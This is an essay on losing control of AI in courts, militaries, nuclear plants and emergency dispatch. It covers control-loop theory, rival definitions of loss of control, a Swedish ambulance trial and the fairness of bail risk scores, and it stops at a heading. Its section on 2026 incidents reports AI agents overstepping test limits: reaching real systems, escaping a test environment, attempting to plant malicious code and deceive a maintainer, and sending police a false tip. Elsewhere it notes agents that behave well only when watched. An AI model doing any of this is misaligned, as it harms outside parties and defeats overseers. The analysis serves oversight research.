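# Loss of control over AI in courts, military operations, nuclear energy and civil defence

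## How people control an AI system in a public institution

Courts, armed forces, nuclear plants and emergency services are critical domains, meaning public functions in which a wrong decision can lead to loss of liberty, loss of life or public disorder. A court can take away a person's liberty, and an army can kill. A nuclear operator protects the people who live nearby from radioactive material, and a civil defence agency can order a city to evacuate. The people affected can rarely choose another institution, and much of the harm is irreversible.

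All four domains now use artificial intelligence (AI). Some courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, and judges and lawyers use language models to search case law and draft text. Armed forces use AI to sort surveillance images, propose targets and steer drones. Nuclear plants use it mostly for more modest tasks, such as spotting early wear in pumps and searching technical records. Emergency services use it to recognise a cardiac arrest from a phone call, rank waiting patients and forecast floods. Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, identified diverse uses in 236 publications on emergency care outside hospitals. They started from the view that these services apply AI inconsistently and understand it poorly.

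The common worry is loss of control, where accountable people can no longer set, correct or stop what an AI-assisted system does in the time the situation allows. A case where people still have control shows more clearly what they could lose.

### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop in which a controller senses the state of a process, decides what to do, acts on the process and senses the result. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this loop to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They take it from STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which the aerospace engineer Nancy Leveson set out in 2004.

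Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, defines an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, the limits it must never leave. A broken part is only one way for that to happen. Older methods explain an accident as a chain of failures, in which moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and the tank bursts. The remedy is then a stronger tank or a spare one. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, an accident in which every part worked as its designers planned. Very sensitive sensors on the landing legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The designers expected this signal, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

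*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of ambulance dispatch in two Swedish regions with about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances. Often two or more patients with low-priority calls were waiting for the same ambulance. The dispatcher selected them on a screen and pressed a button, and software scored each patient's risk. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance. A reasonable safety constraint would be that no free ambulance goes to one patient while a sicker one waits.

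The controlled process is the patients, crews, vehicles and roads that the service is trying to manage. The sensors are the dispatch room's sources of information about that process, mainly the phone call, the nurse's notes and the vehicles' reported positions. The dispatcher is the controller, whose process model is a working mental picture of who is sickest and which crew is free. The actuator is the order to the crew, together with the crew and vehicle that carry it out.

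The AI's place in this loop depends on whose role is being considered. For the health authority that runs the service, the AI is part of the controlled process and people supervise it. Barrett and colleagues work out this case in detail. For the dispatcher, the software is an adviser. Barrett and colleagues leave that arrangement for later work, but Leveson had already argued that a decision aid controls the process indirectly and has to contain a model of it, so it is wrong to call the aid harmless just because a person makes the final choice.

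Any part of the loop can lead to poor care for a patient even when every component is working. The sensors can miss important information. A telephone does not transmit blood pressure, and the Swedish software scored free text only by words and word pairs that had occurred more than 500 times in past notes, so an unusual phrase describing an unusual emergency would add nothing to the score. Feedback about the controller's own actions can also mislead. Leveson recounts that in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the control room indicator showed the electrical power to a valve and not the valve's actual position. A dispatch screen would mislead in the same way if it displayed "sent" once the order had left the computer, whether or not a crew had set off.

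Process models become outdated. Traditional dispatch software relies on fixed rules or static lookup tables, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026). A table of travel times that is right on average will be wrong during a flood. A trained model has a similar weakness because it learns from past data. The Swedish team worried that changes in note-taking or in the mix of callers would make their software perform worse. Early in the trial they thought they saw signs of this, and they retrained the model on fresh data.

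The dispatcher also needs a mental model of the software. In the trial, a red mark meant that the software had high confidence in its ranking, and an orange mark meant that it had low confidence. A dispatcher who took red to mean "gravely ill" would misread the display even though it was working correctly. Similar confusion contributed to a fatal plane crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot entered the letter R for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the flight computer used R for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

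Barrett and colleagues use the term "control algorithm" for the rule that turns information into orders, even when a person carries it out. For example, dispatchers commonly send the nearest idle ambulance, according to *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025). Each choice is sensible on its own, but several in a row can leave a district without an ambulance shortly before an emergency there.

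Barrett and colleagues describe four ways an order can go wrong: nobody gives it, somebody gives it needlessly, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Standing an ambulance down two minutes too soon is an example of the last. Delay makes all four problems worse, because the controller is always acting on slightly outdated information.

A control loop can also degrade gradually, with no single event to mark the change. According to Leveson, the owners of the Bhopal chemical plant had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff over a long period before the 1984 disaster, until almost any mistake would have released the gas. Barrett and colleagues expect systems that include AI to degrade in the same way, as people grow complacent after a quiet year and supervisors' understanding fails to keep up as the software changes.

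### What it takes to be in control

The engineering picture leaves out how goals are set, which matters for public institutions. It assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as safe and that the loop only has to keep things there. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever people do. Under this definition, control depends on what people can get done, whether or not they command any particular machine, so an institution can lose control without an AI gaining it.

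One of the four conditions for control that Chin and colleagues name is that whoever is in control can set goals and later change them. A computer cannot measure "greatest need", so the Swedish team picked four stand-ins: abnormal findings when the crew arrives, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. They weighted these 4:2:1:1, and choosing those weights is a health policy decision. The team published its code, so another region could inspect the weights and change them. A region that rented a closed product whose weights only the supplier could change would give up part of its control, even if every ambulance arrived on time.

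They also require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much like the one described above. Like Leveson, they draw on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and hold that whoever decides must have a good model of the process, because nobody can judge what an intervention will do without one.

Control also requires capacity. Ashby's principle of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are kinds of disturbance to the plan. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a Welsh control room where this difference is plain. Two people working 12-hour shifts watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency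 calls a day, more than one a minute, for the 15 or so that need an intensive care team. They are free to examine any call but cannot examine all of them closely.

AI could help with that, and Wilson and colleagues think the initial sorting of calls is the most promising place to try it. AI can also make the problem worse. Chin and colleagues point to courts overwhelmed by a growing amount of AI-generated fake evidence while the number of judges stays the same, and to people who lose their skills after relying on a machine for a long time.

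Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goal of the whole. A hospital that holds ambulance crews at its door to protect its own waiting times has a sensible aim but hinders the ambulance service. Software trained on stand-ins for the real goal may also work against the whole. The Swedish researchers could not assume that their four outcomes captured real need, so they judged the trial by a separate score based on patients' vital signs.

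Strict rules align what people do, but they also limit how people can respond. If the dispatcher always had to follow the software's mark, they could not choose to prioritise a patient who is lying outdoors in the cold.

Some social theorists reject the vocabulary of control. Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a political system from outside, only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions so that it tends towards a desired result is already control, though imperfect, and that without the word one cannot distinguish an institution that can still steer from one that cannot. Their reply seems right for courts and armies, which run on formal duties and orders. It implies that control comes in degrees and always belongs to a particular person or body. For example, a dispatcher may have good control of tonight's shift while the health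 authority has lost control of what the service is for.

### Advisers, automatic controllers and agents

How much control a person keeps depends on the kind of system. With decision support, software scores, ranks, drafts or recommends, and a person formally decides. The Swedish tool is of this kind, and its trial illustrates Leveson's warning about decision aids by measuring how much the software's advice influenced dispatchers. They sent the first ambulance to the software's top-ranked patient 54.0% of the time when the mark was hidden and 80.9% of the time when they could see it.

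The mark improved decisions slightly overall. The first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of situations with the mark and 62.5% without it, compared with 55.7% expected from random choice. Spangler and colleagues warn that the result is of borderline statistical significance. There is little evidence from elsewhere. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies, of which only two were randomised trials, and those two did not show consistent improvement.

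The typical danger of decision support is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Whether agreement with the machine reflects this bias depends on whether the person would have noticed a bad recommendation. In the trial, dispatchers would have chosen the sickest patient in an estimated 72.2% of situations if they had always followed the software, more often than they did. With the mark on screen, the median time from comparing patients to dispatching an ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. Dispatchers may have settled easy cases faster or checked less, and the trial does not separate the two.

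In supervised automation, the software gives the order itself while a person watches and can step in. Leveson's standard diagram of this arrangement shows two lines between the supervisor and the process that bypass the computer, one for observing the process and one for acting on it. Without these direct connections, the supervisor has to rely on the software's reports and can intervene only in ways the software allows.

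Such systems need a decision threshold, the score or probability at which an output triggers detention, attack, shutdown or a warning. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless the predictions are perfect. If *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed danger, acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). For example, if missing a critical patient is 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, an ambulance should go whenever the probability that the patient is critical exceeds 5%. Data can improve the estimate of that probability, but the 19 is a value judgement that somebody accountable has to make. The Swedish team set the threshold between red and orange so that about half the cases fell on each side, which was harmless for colouring a mark but would be a poor way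 to decide who gets an ambulance.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and can act on other systems. An agent told to keep waiting times under 15 minutes might move vehicles between stations, call in off-duty crews and ask hospitals to clear beds. No person chose these sub-goals. Chin and colleagues therefore allow that an AI counts as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without making any claim about consciousness.

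The hard part for the people in charge is then keeping their process model accurate. Barrett and colleagues list ways it can be wrong: the agent may have learned a goal that matches the intended one in every test but differs from it in use, it may be more or less capable than its supervisors believe, or it may behave well only when misbehaviour is likely to be detected. When an agent acts faster than people can respond to its reports, they also have to predict what it will do, and Barrett and colleagues expect those predictions to be poor.

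## What counts as losing control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for events as different as a coding assistant deleting a company's database and the extinction of humanity. It already had several meanings in the critical domains before AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found US defence documents that used it for an enemy taking over a weapon and others that used it for stolen information. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. The choice of definition affects which incidents a company must report and when a government starts an emergency plan.

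### Four definitions

Four documents that define loss of control over AI differ on almost every element of the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence and was written by an international group of experts. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out commitments for companies that build the most capable models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of very large models take part in government testing. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a practical test for military operations.

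| Definition | What has to fail | Condition on harm or recovery | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans' ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | None | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The system's good behaviour, in any of seven ways | Only one of the seven mentions harm | None |
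| Eurasia Review | Accountable people's ability to prevent, interrupt or contain actions outside the system's authorised scope | The actions are consequential | The time the mission requires |

The Safety Report's definition of losing control is narrow when applied to public institutions. It covers only "general-purpose" AI, which leaves out software built for one task, such as a bail score or a flood model. The AI must also be outside "anyone's" control, so the definition excludes cases where the wrong people are in control, such as when a court can no longer change its scoring tool but the supplier can. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps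 the older phrase.

The Code's definition is much broader, since people need to lose only one of three abilities and no harm has to follow. Stix and colleagues reject a literal reading of "reliably", which would mean people have already lost control of every current model, because none follows instructions every time. Their reason is that the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The word "model" is also a problem, because a developer could shut down a model while orders it had already issued kept moving through a customer's computers.

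The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control has seven alternatives, including breaking an operator's rules, acting beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. All seven describe what the system does, regardless of whether anybody could have stopped it. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 meets the definition because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. The bill refers repeatedly to "designers or operators", who may want different things. If a police force orders software to do something its designer ruled out, the software goes beyond its intended scope by obeying. A later draft bill in the House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident but leaves the phrase out of its definitions.

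Only the defence test includes a deadline. Somebody has to detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked. People therefore keep control only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(deliver) + *t*(confirm) < *T*

where *T* is the time available before unacceptable harm. A perfect off switch is useless if detection alone takes longer than *T*. The test also makes clear whose control matters, namely the people accountable for the operation. Its weak point is the phrase about authorised scope. If a judge signs every risk score unread, the software never leaves its authorised scope, and the test registers no failure.

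A better definition for the critical domains is based on whether accountable people can still set, correct or stop the system in time. This definition keeps the time limit and covers both single-purpose software and cases where a judge can no longer tell when a score is wrong. It does not specify how serious the loss is.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues measure seriousness by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

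Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A deviation, which they do not count as loss of control, does some harm but is easy to contain. In one of their examples, a coding system deleted a database although its user had told it to change nothing. In another, an agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

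To place the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They converted each cost in dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That threshold comes from a US government risk assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, a figure then adjusted for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion. Eight counted as bounded loss, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, counted as strict loss.

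The weakness of this method is that it uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the literature offered almost nothing on persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph has only one dimension in practice. The paper accepts that severity and persistence can differ but considers them close enough in these 12 cases. In the critical domains they often differ. If an automated air defence battery shoots down an airliner, the event is severe but does not persist, since a minute later there is nothing left to interrupt.

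Stix and colleagues also infer from the lack of scenarios with low costs that loss of control does not include small events. But they selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people writing on that subject have little reason to describe minor incidents.

Money is a particularly poor measure of harm in courts. If a state valued each month of wrongful detention at $100,000, software would have to cause 14,000 such months to reach $1.4 billion, the threshold for counting as more than a deviation. Stix and colleagues call cost an imperfect proxy and suggest that others could measure effects on health or wellbeing. Their three degrees are useful for describing how bad an event was, but a court or an ambulance service should ignore the $1.4 billion threshold.

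### Error, misuse, breakdown and the two kinds of loss

An AI system can do harm while people remain in control of it. If a bail score is wrong but the judge notices and releases the defendant, the judge has corrected a software error. If an official uses the score to jail political opponents, this is misuse, because the software works as directed and the fault lies in the official's aim. If a dispatch server fails and the staff carry on with paper maps, this is an ordinary breakdown, and the maps are the fallback, the means of continuing without the AI.

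Errors, breakdowns and misuse can all turn into loss of control. An error becomes loss of control when nobody can discover it, or when it is corrected only after the defendant has served the sentence. A breakdown becomes loss of control when nobody remembers how to work from maps without the AI system. Misuse can overlap with loss of control from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

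Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines human control, for example by concealing what it is doing or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people stop exercising real oversight. The *Singapore Consensus* includes both. The Safety Report limits its section on loss of control to the active kind and covers some forms of over-reliance in a section on human autonomy.

The Safety Report lists three conditions for active loss of control: the system is capable of undermining control, it tends to use that capability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Passive loss requires no special capability or hostile tendency. A simple points score could cause it if judges relied on the score instead of reading the files, so passive loss may be the more immediate danger in a courtroom. It is also harder to date. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because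 people may be unable to say when they lost it. Evidence about these slow effects is thin. The Safety Report notes growing evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI, but treats the idea that such effects add up across whole institutions as highly speculative.

### A stop order that does not reach every agent

Some failures are neither active nor passive. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical example in which the operator of a military logistics system discovers that the system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order. But the system had already delegated part of the work to a software agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

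Under the defence test, the operator has lost control of the operation. The Safety Report's definition would exclude the case because somebody can presumably find the stray agent and switch it off at moderate cost. The Code would probably include it, though a lawyer could argue that the army could still shut down the model and that the fault lay in the software around it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would include it too, and would have done so even if the operator had cancelled every change with an hour to spare. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation unless the lost shipments cost more than $1.4 billion. If the shipments were blood for a field hospital, people could die even though the losses were a tiny fraction of that amount.

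The order never reached the agent, so the agent need not have resisted anything, and the operator was not complacent. Stix and colleagues allow for such cases when they name "pure malfunctions" as a cause of loss of control alongside misalignment, which means that a system's goals conflict with what people intend. The Eurasia Review article similarly requires no proof that the machine meant to defy anyone. That seems right, because an institution that looked only for AI systems that resist orders and supervisors who are complacent would miss a permission that somebody forgot to withdraw.

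The confirmation on the screen makes this worse because it gives the operator no reason to keep checking. The article therefore distinguishes three findings. A boundary violation occurred if the system exceeded its authority. Operational control failed if people could not contain the system in time. Control is unverified if the evidence is missing or unreliable, in which case the organisation should reduce the system's permissions until it can show that its authority over the system works.

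### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations, across 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world.

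Nine of the 10 runs that went out of bounds used Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model was used in 43 runs in total, so it went out of bounds in about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case.

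The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until a security alert on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of this evaluation. If the maintainer had accepted the code before the alert, even this quick response might have come too late. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance. Under the defence test, this was a boundary violation that people contained, with some luck.

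Anthropic took much longer to find its own cases. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. In September it added a fourth, from January, which it had missed in its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found only in August.

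The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access, and the models largely treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data, and Fortune (2026) reports that this was the only case in which a model continued after it had apparent evidence that the system was real.

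In the January incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible, then tried eight times to leave the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. People had failed to give it a way to stop, and it went on to look for other ways to finish. This is a different problem from the usual worry that an agent will refuse to stop.

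Of these incidents, only OpenAI's was an escape. Its agent broke out of its test environment, as the security company Sophos points out. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, and Anthropic's went through an opening that the testers had left by mistake. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it later reviewed recent evaluations inside its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it tests models, and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. A stronger barrier might have held OpenAI's agent, whereas Anthropic mainly needed to check its own settings. Both companies had tested without the extra safeguards on their public models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

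On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, some of them from ordinary internal use. In most of them the model had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies, and that the company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

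In one of these cases, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the department's safeguards caught the message as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and would not have known to withdraw it before then if a detective had followed it. The department called the two-month delay unacceptable.

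None of these incidents meets the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control at moderate cost. They are deviations by the standard of Stix and colleagues. All of them fall under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because each agent went beyond its intended scope. The deadline is the most revealing measure, because people acted within hours or days once they knew, but took between three days and about seven months to find out. That delay could easily exceed the time available in a court or a control room.

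### Whether a broad definition cries wolf

Stix and colleagues worry that if people call minor malfunctions a loss of control, others will dismiss the whole danger as speculation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's narrow definition on the grounds that a catastrophe needs a different and more urgent response than other incidents do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for the extreme scenarios, though it supports continued monitoring.

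The worry is justified for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which covers a chatbot that writes too many words. It applies less to a definition based on whether accountable people can act in time, because most malfunctions don't prevent them from doing so. A narrow definition that requires control to be impossible to regain also has a drawback, because nobody can verify this during an incident, and people find out only afterwards, when the knowledge is of little use.

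How broadly to define loss of control depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed danger, as does the threshold for sending an ambulance. A broad definition is suitable for deciding whether to suspend an agent's permissions for an afternoon, because doing so usually does little harm. Declaring a national emergency is very disruptive, so that decision needs a narrow definition.

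Graded schemes already exist. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. The Code sets its reporting deadlines by outcome. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health or an infringement of fundamental rights, during which a person could remain in jail.

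### Whether people ever had control

The kind of control that matters to an institution comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to systems far less intelligent than humans. A dispatcher who could recall an ambulance yesterday but cannot today has lost some control, and anyone can check this by trying to recall one. Chin and colleagues cite an argument by Lee (2021) that people never had control and so cannot lose it. This is correct if control means complete command, since no minister has ever had that over an army and developers cannot fully predict what a model will do.

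The objection describes some of the 2026 incidents better than the word "loss" does. Anthropic did not have control of its January test to begin with, because the test had a route to the internet that the testers did not know about. For months nobody noticed what the model had done with that route. In a case like that, investigators should look at the decision to run the system at least as closely as at the system's behaviour. The same applies to a court that has never checked whether its judges can recognise and overrule a bad risk score, because its control is unverified even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

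## Courts: judgments that a person must be able to contest

Control in a court means that an identifiable judge decides the case and gives reasons, that the losing party can challenge the decision, and that a higher court can reverse it. In 1992, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that courts must state their grounds clearly enough for a defendant to make use of an appeal. The case concerned a Greek air force officer named Hadjianastassiou, whom a military court had convicted of disclosing secrets. He received the military court's full written reasons only after the deadline for his final appeal, so the European judges found his trial unfair. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also gives anyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher court review the conviction and sentence.

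An appeal works as a control loop in which the losing party detects an error, a higher court decides whether it is real, and a new order corrects it. A bail hearing can take minutes but an appeal can take months, so a defendant wrongly jailed before trial may be free again before anyone reviews the decision. The losing party may also have no lawyer and no way to examine the software that influenced the judge, which makes errors harder to detect.

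### How a risk score is made

Developers of a risk score start with records of past defendants. Each record lists facts the court knew at the time, such as age and earlier convictions, and what the defendant did after release. The developers then look for the weights on those facts that best predict what the defendants did.

One widely discussed example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some US courts use in bail decisions. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the PSA uses nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor, and race and gender are not used. The PSA weights the factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores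 and flag into a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail.

These tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on them and found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others use older statistical methods, and the PSA's developers appear to have rounded their weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

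The records are a flawed measure of behaviour. Researchers usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so they miss unreported crimes, and a heavily policed district can look more dangerous than it is. Researchers also cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle whether to jail a defendant who has a 35% chance of reoffending. By the threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*), a court that jails everyone above 20% treats a crime by a released defendant as four times as bad as jailing somebody harmless. At a cut-off of 50%, it treats the two as equally bad. Judges have always made this trade-off, some more strictly than others, but a defence lawyer can argue with a judge about it in open court. When a designer sets the cut-off, the judge sees only the words "high risk", which look like a finding of fact. The PSA's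 recommendation formula takes account of each jurisdiction's own tolerance for risk, so some of the choice stays in public hands, but the defendant still has nobody at the hearing to argue with about it.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Suppose a court uses the same tool on two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group A, 50% would reoffend if released, and in group B, 20% would. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend.

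| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool looks fair to a judge, because a flag means the same thing in both groups. It looks unfair to a harmless member of group A, who is four times as likely to get a wrongful flag as a harmless member of group B. The gap follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that would reoffend, then

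share wrongly flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders caught

where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The other terms are the same for both, so the error rates must differ by a factor of four.

A designer could require equal error rates instead. If the tool flagged 60% of reoffenders and 10% of those who did not reoffend in both groups, a flag would be correct 86% of the time in group A but only 60% of the time in group B. A judge would then have much weaker evidence against a flagged defendant in group B than against one in group A.

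This conflict was behind the best-known dispute over risk scores. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the commercial tool COMPAS had labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, and both claims could be true.

Judges face the same conflict, because it applies to anyone who makes imperfect predictions about groups that reoffend at different rates. Researchers can at least see the problem in a tool by calculating its error rates, but they have often measured only one side of the conflict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools generally about as accurate across racial groups, with three studies finding them less accurate for defendants of colour. That review judged the tools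 by whether a flag meant the same thing in each group, so it could have missed a gap like the one between 40% and 10%.

### Whether the scores beat the judges

Researchers usually rate a risk tool by its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Accuracy is a worse measure, because if only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is 95% accurate even though it identifies none of those who do.

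Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. When a tool in that range compares a defendant who later has the predicted outcome with one who does not, it rates the wrong defendant as riskier about three times in ten. Its scores are useful information but a weak basis for jailing any particular person.

Human judges are a weak standard to compare AI against, though. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants. Studies of asylum cases have found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. A defendant whose freedom depends on which judge is on duty has good reason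 to complain, but an appeal rarely helps, because each decision looks defensible by itself.

The strongest evidence for algorithms comes from a simulation that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They trained a machine learning model on bail cases and had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because courts assigned cases at random to judges of differing leniency, the researchers could base this estimate on defendants whom more lenient judges had released. The model could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

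The simulation also showed that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to be too harsh with low-risk people accused of something serious. A model that merely imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it left out the random variation in their decisions.

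These gains assume that the court follows the algorithm, and Kleinberg's model was more sophisticated than the tools that courts use. A field trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, had less favourable results. Court staff calculated the score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases and found that the judge made about as many mistakes with the score as without it. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well, especially non-white defendants. The data did not favour the tool over the judge whether the researchers counted a needless cash bail as a hundredth as harmful as a missed offence, a hundred times as harmful, or anywhere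 in between.

### Whether judges rely on scores too much

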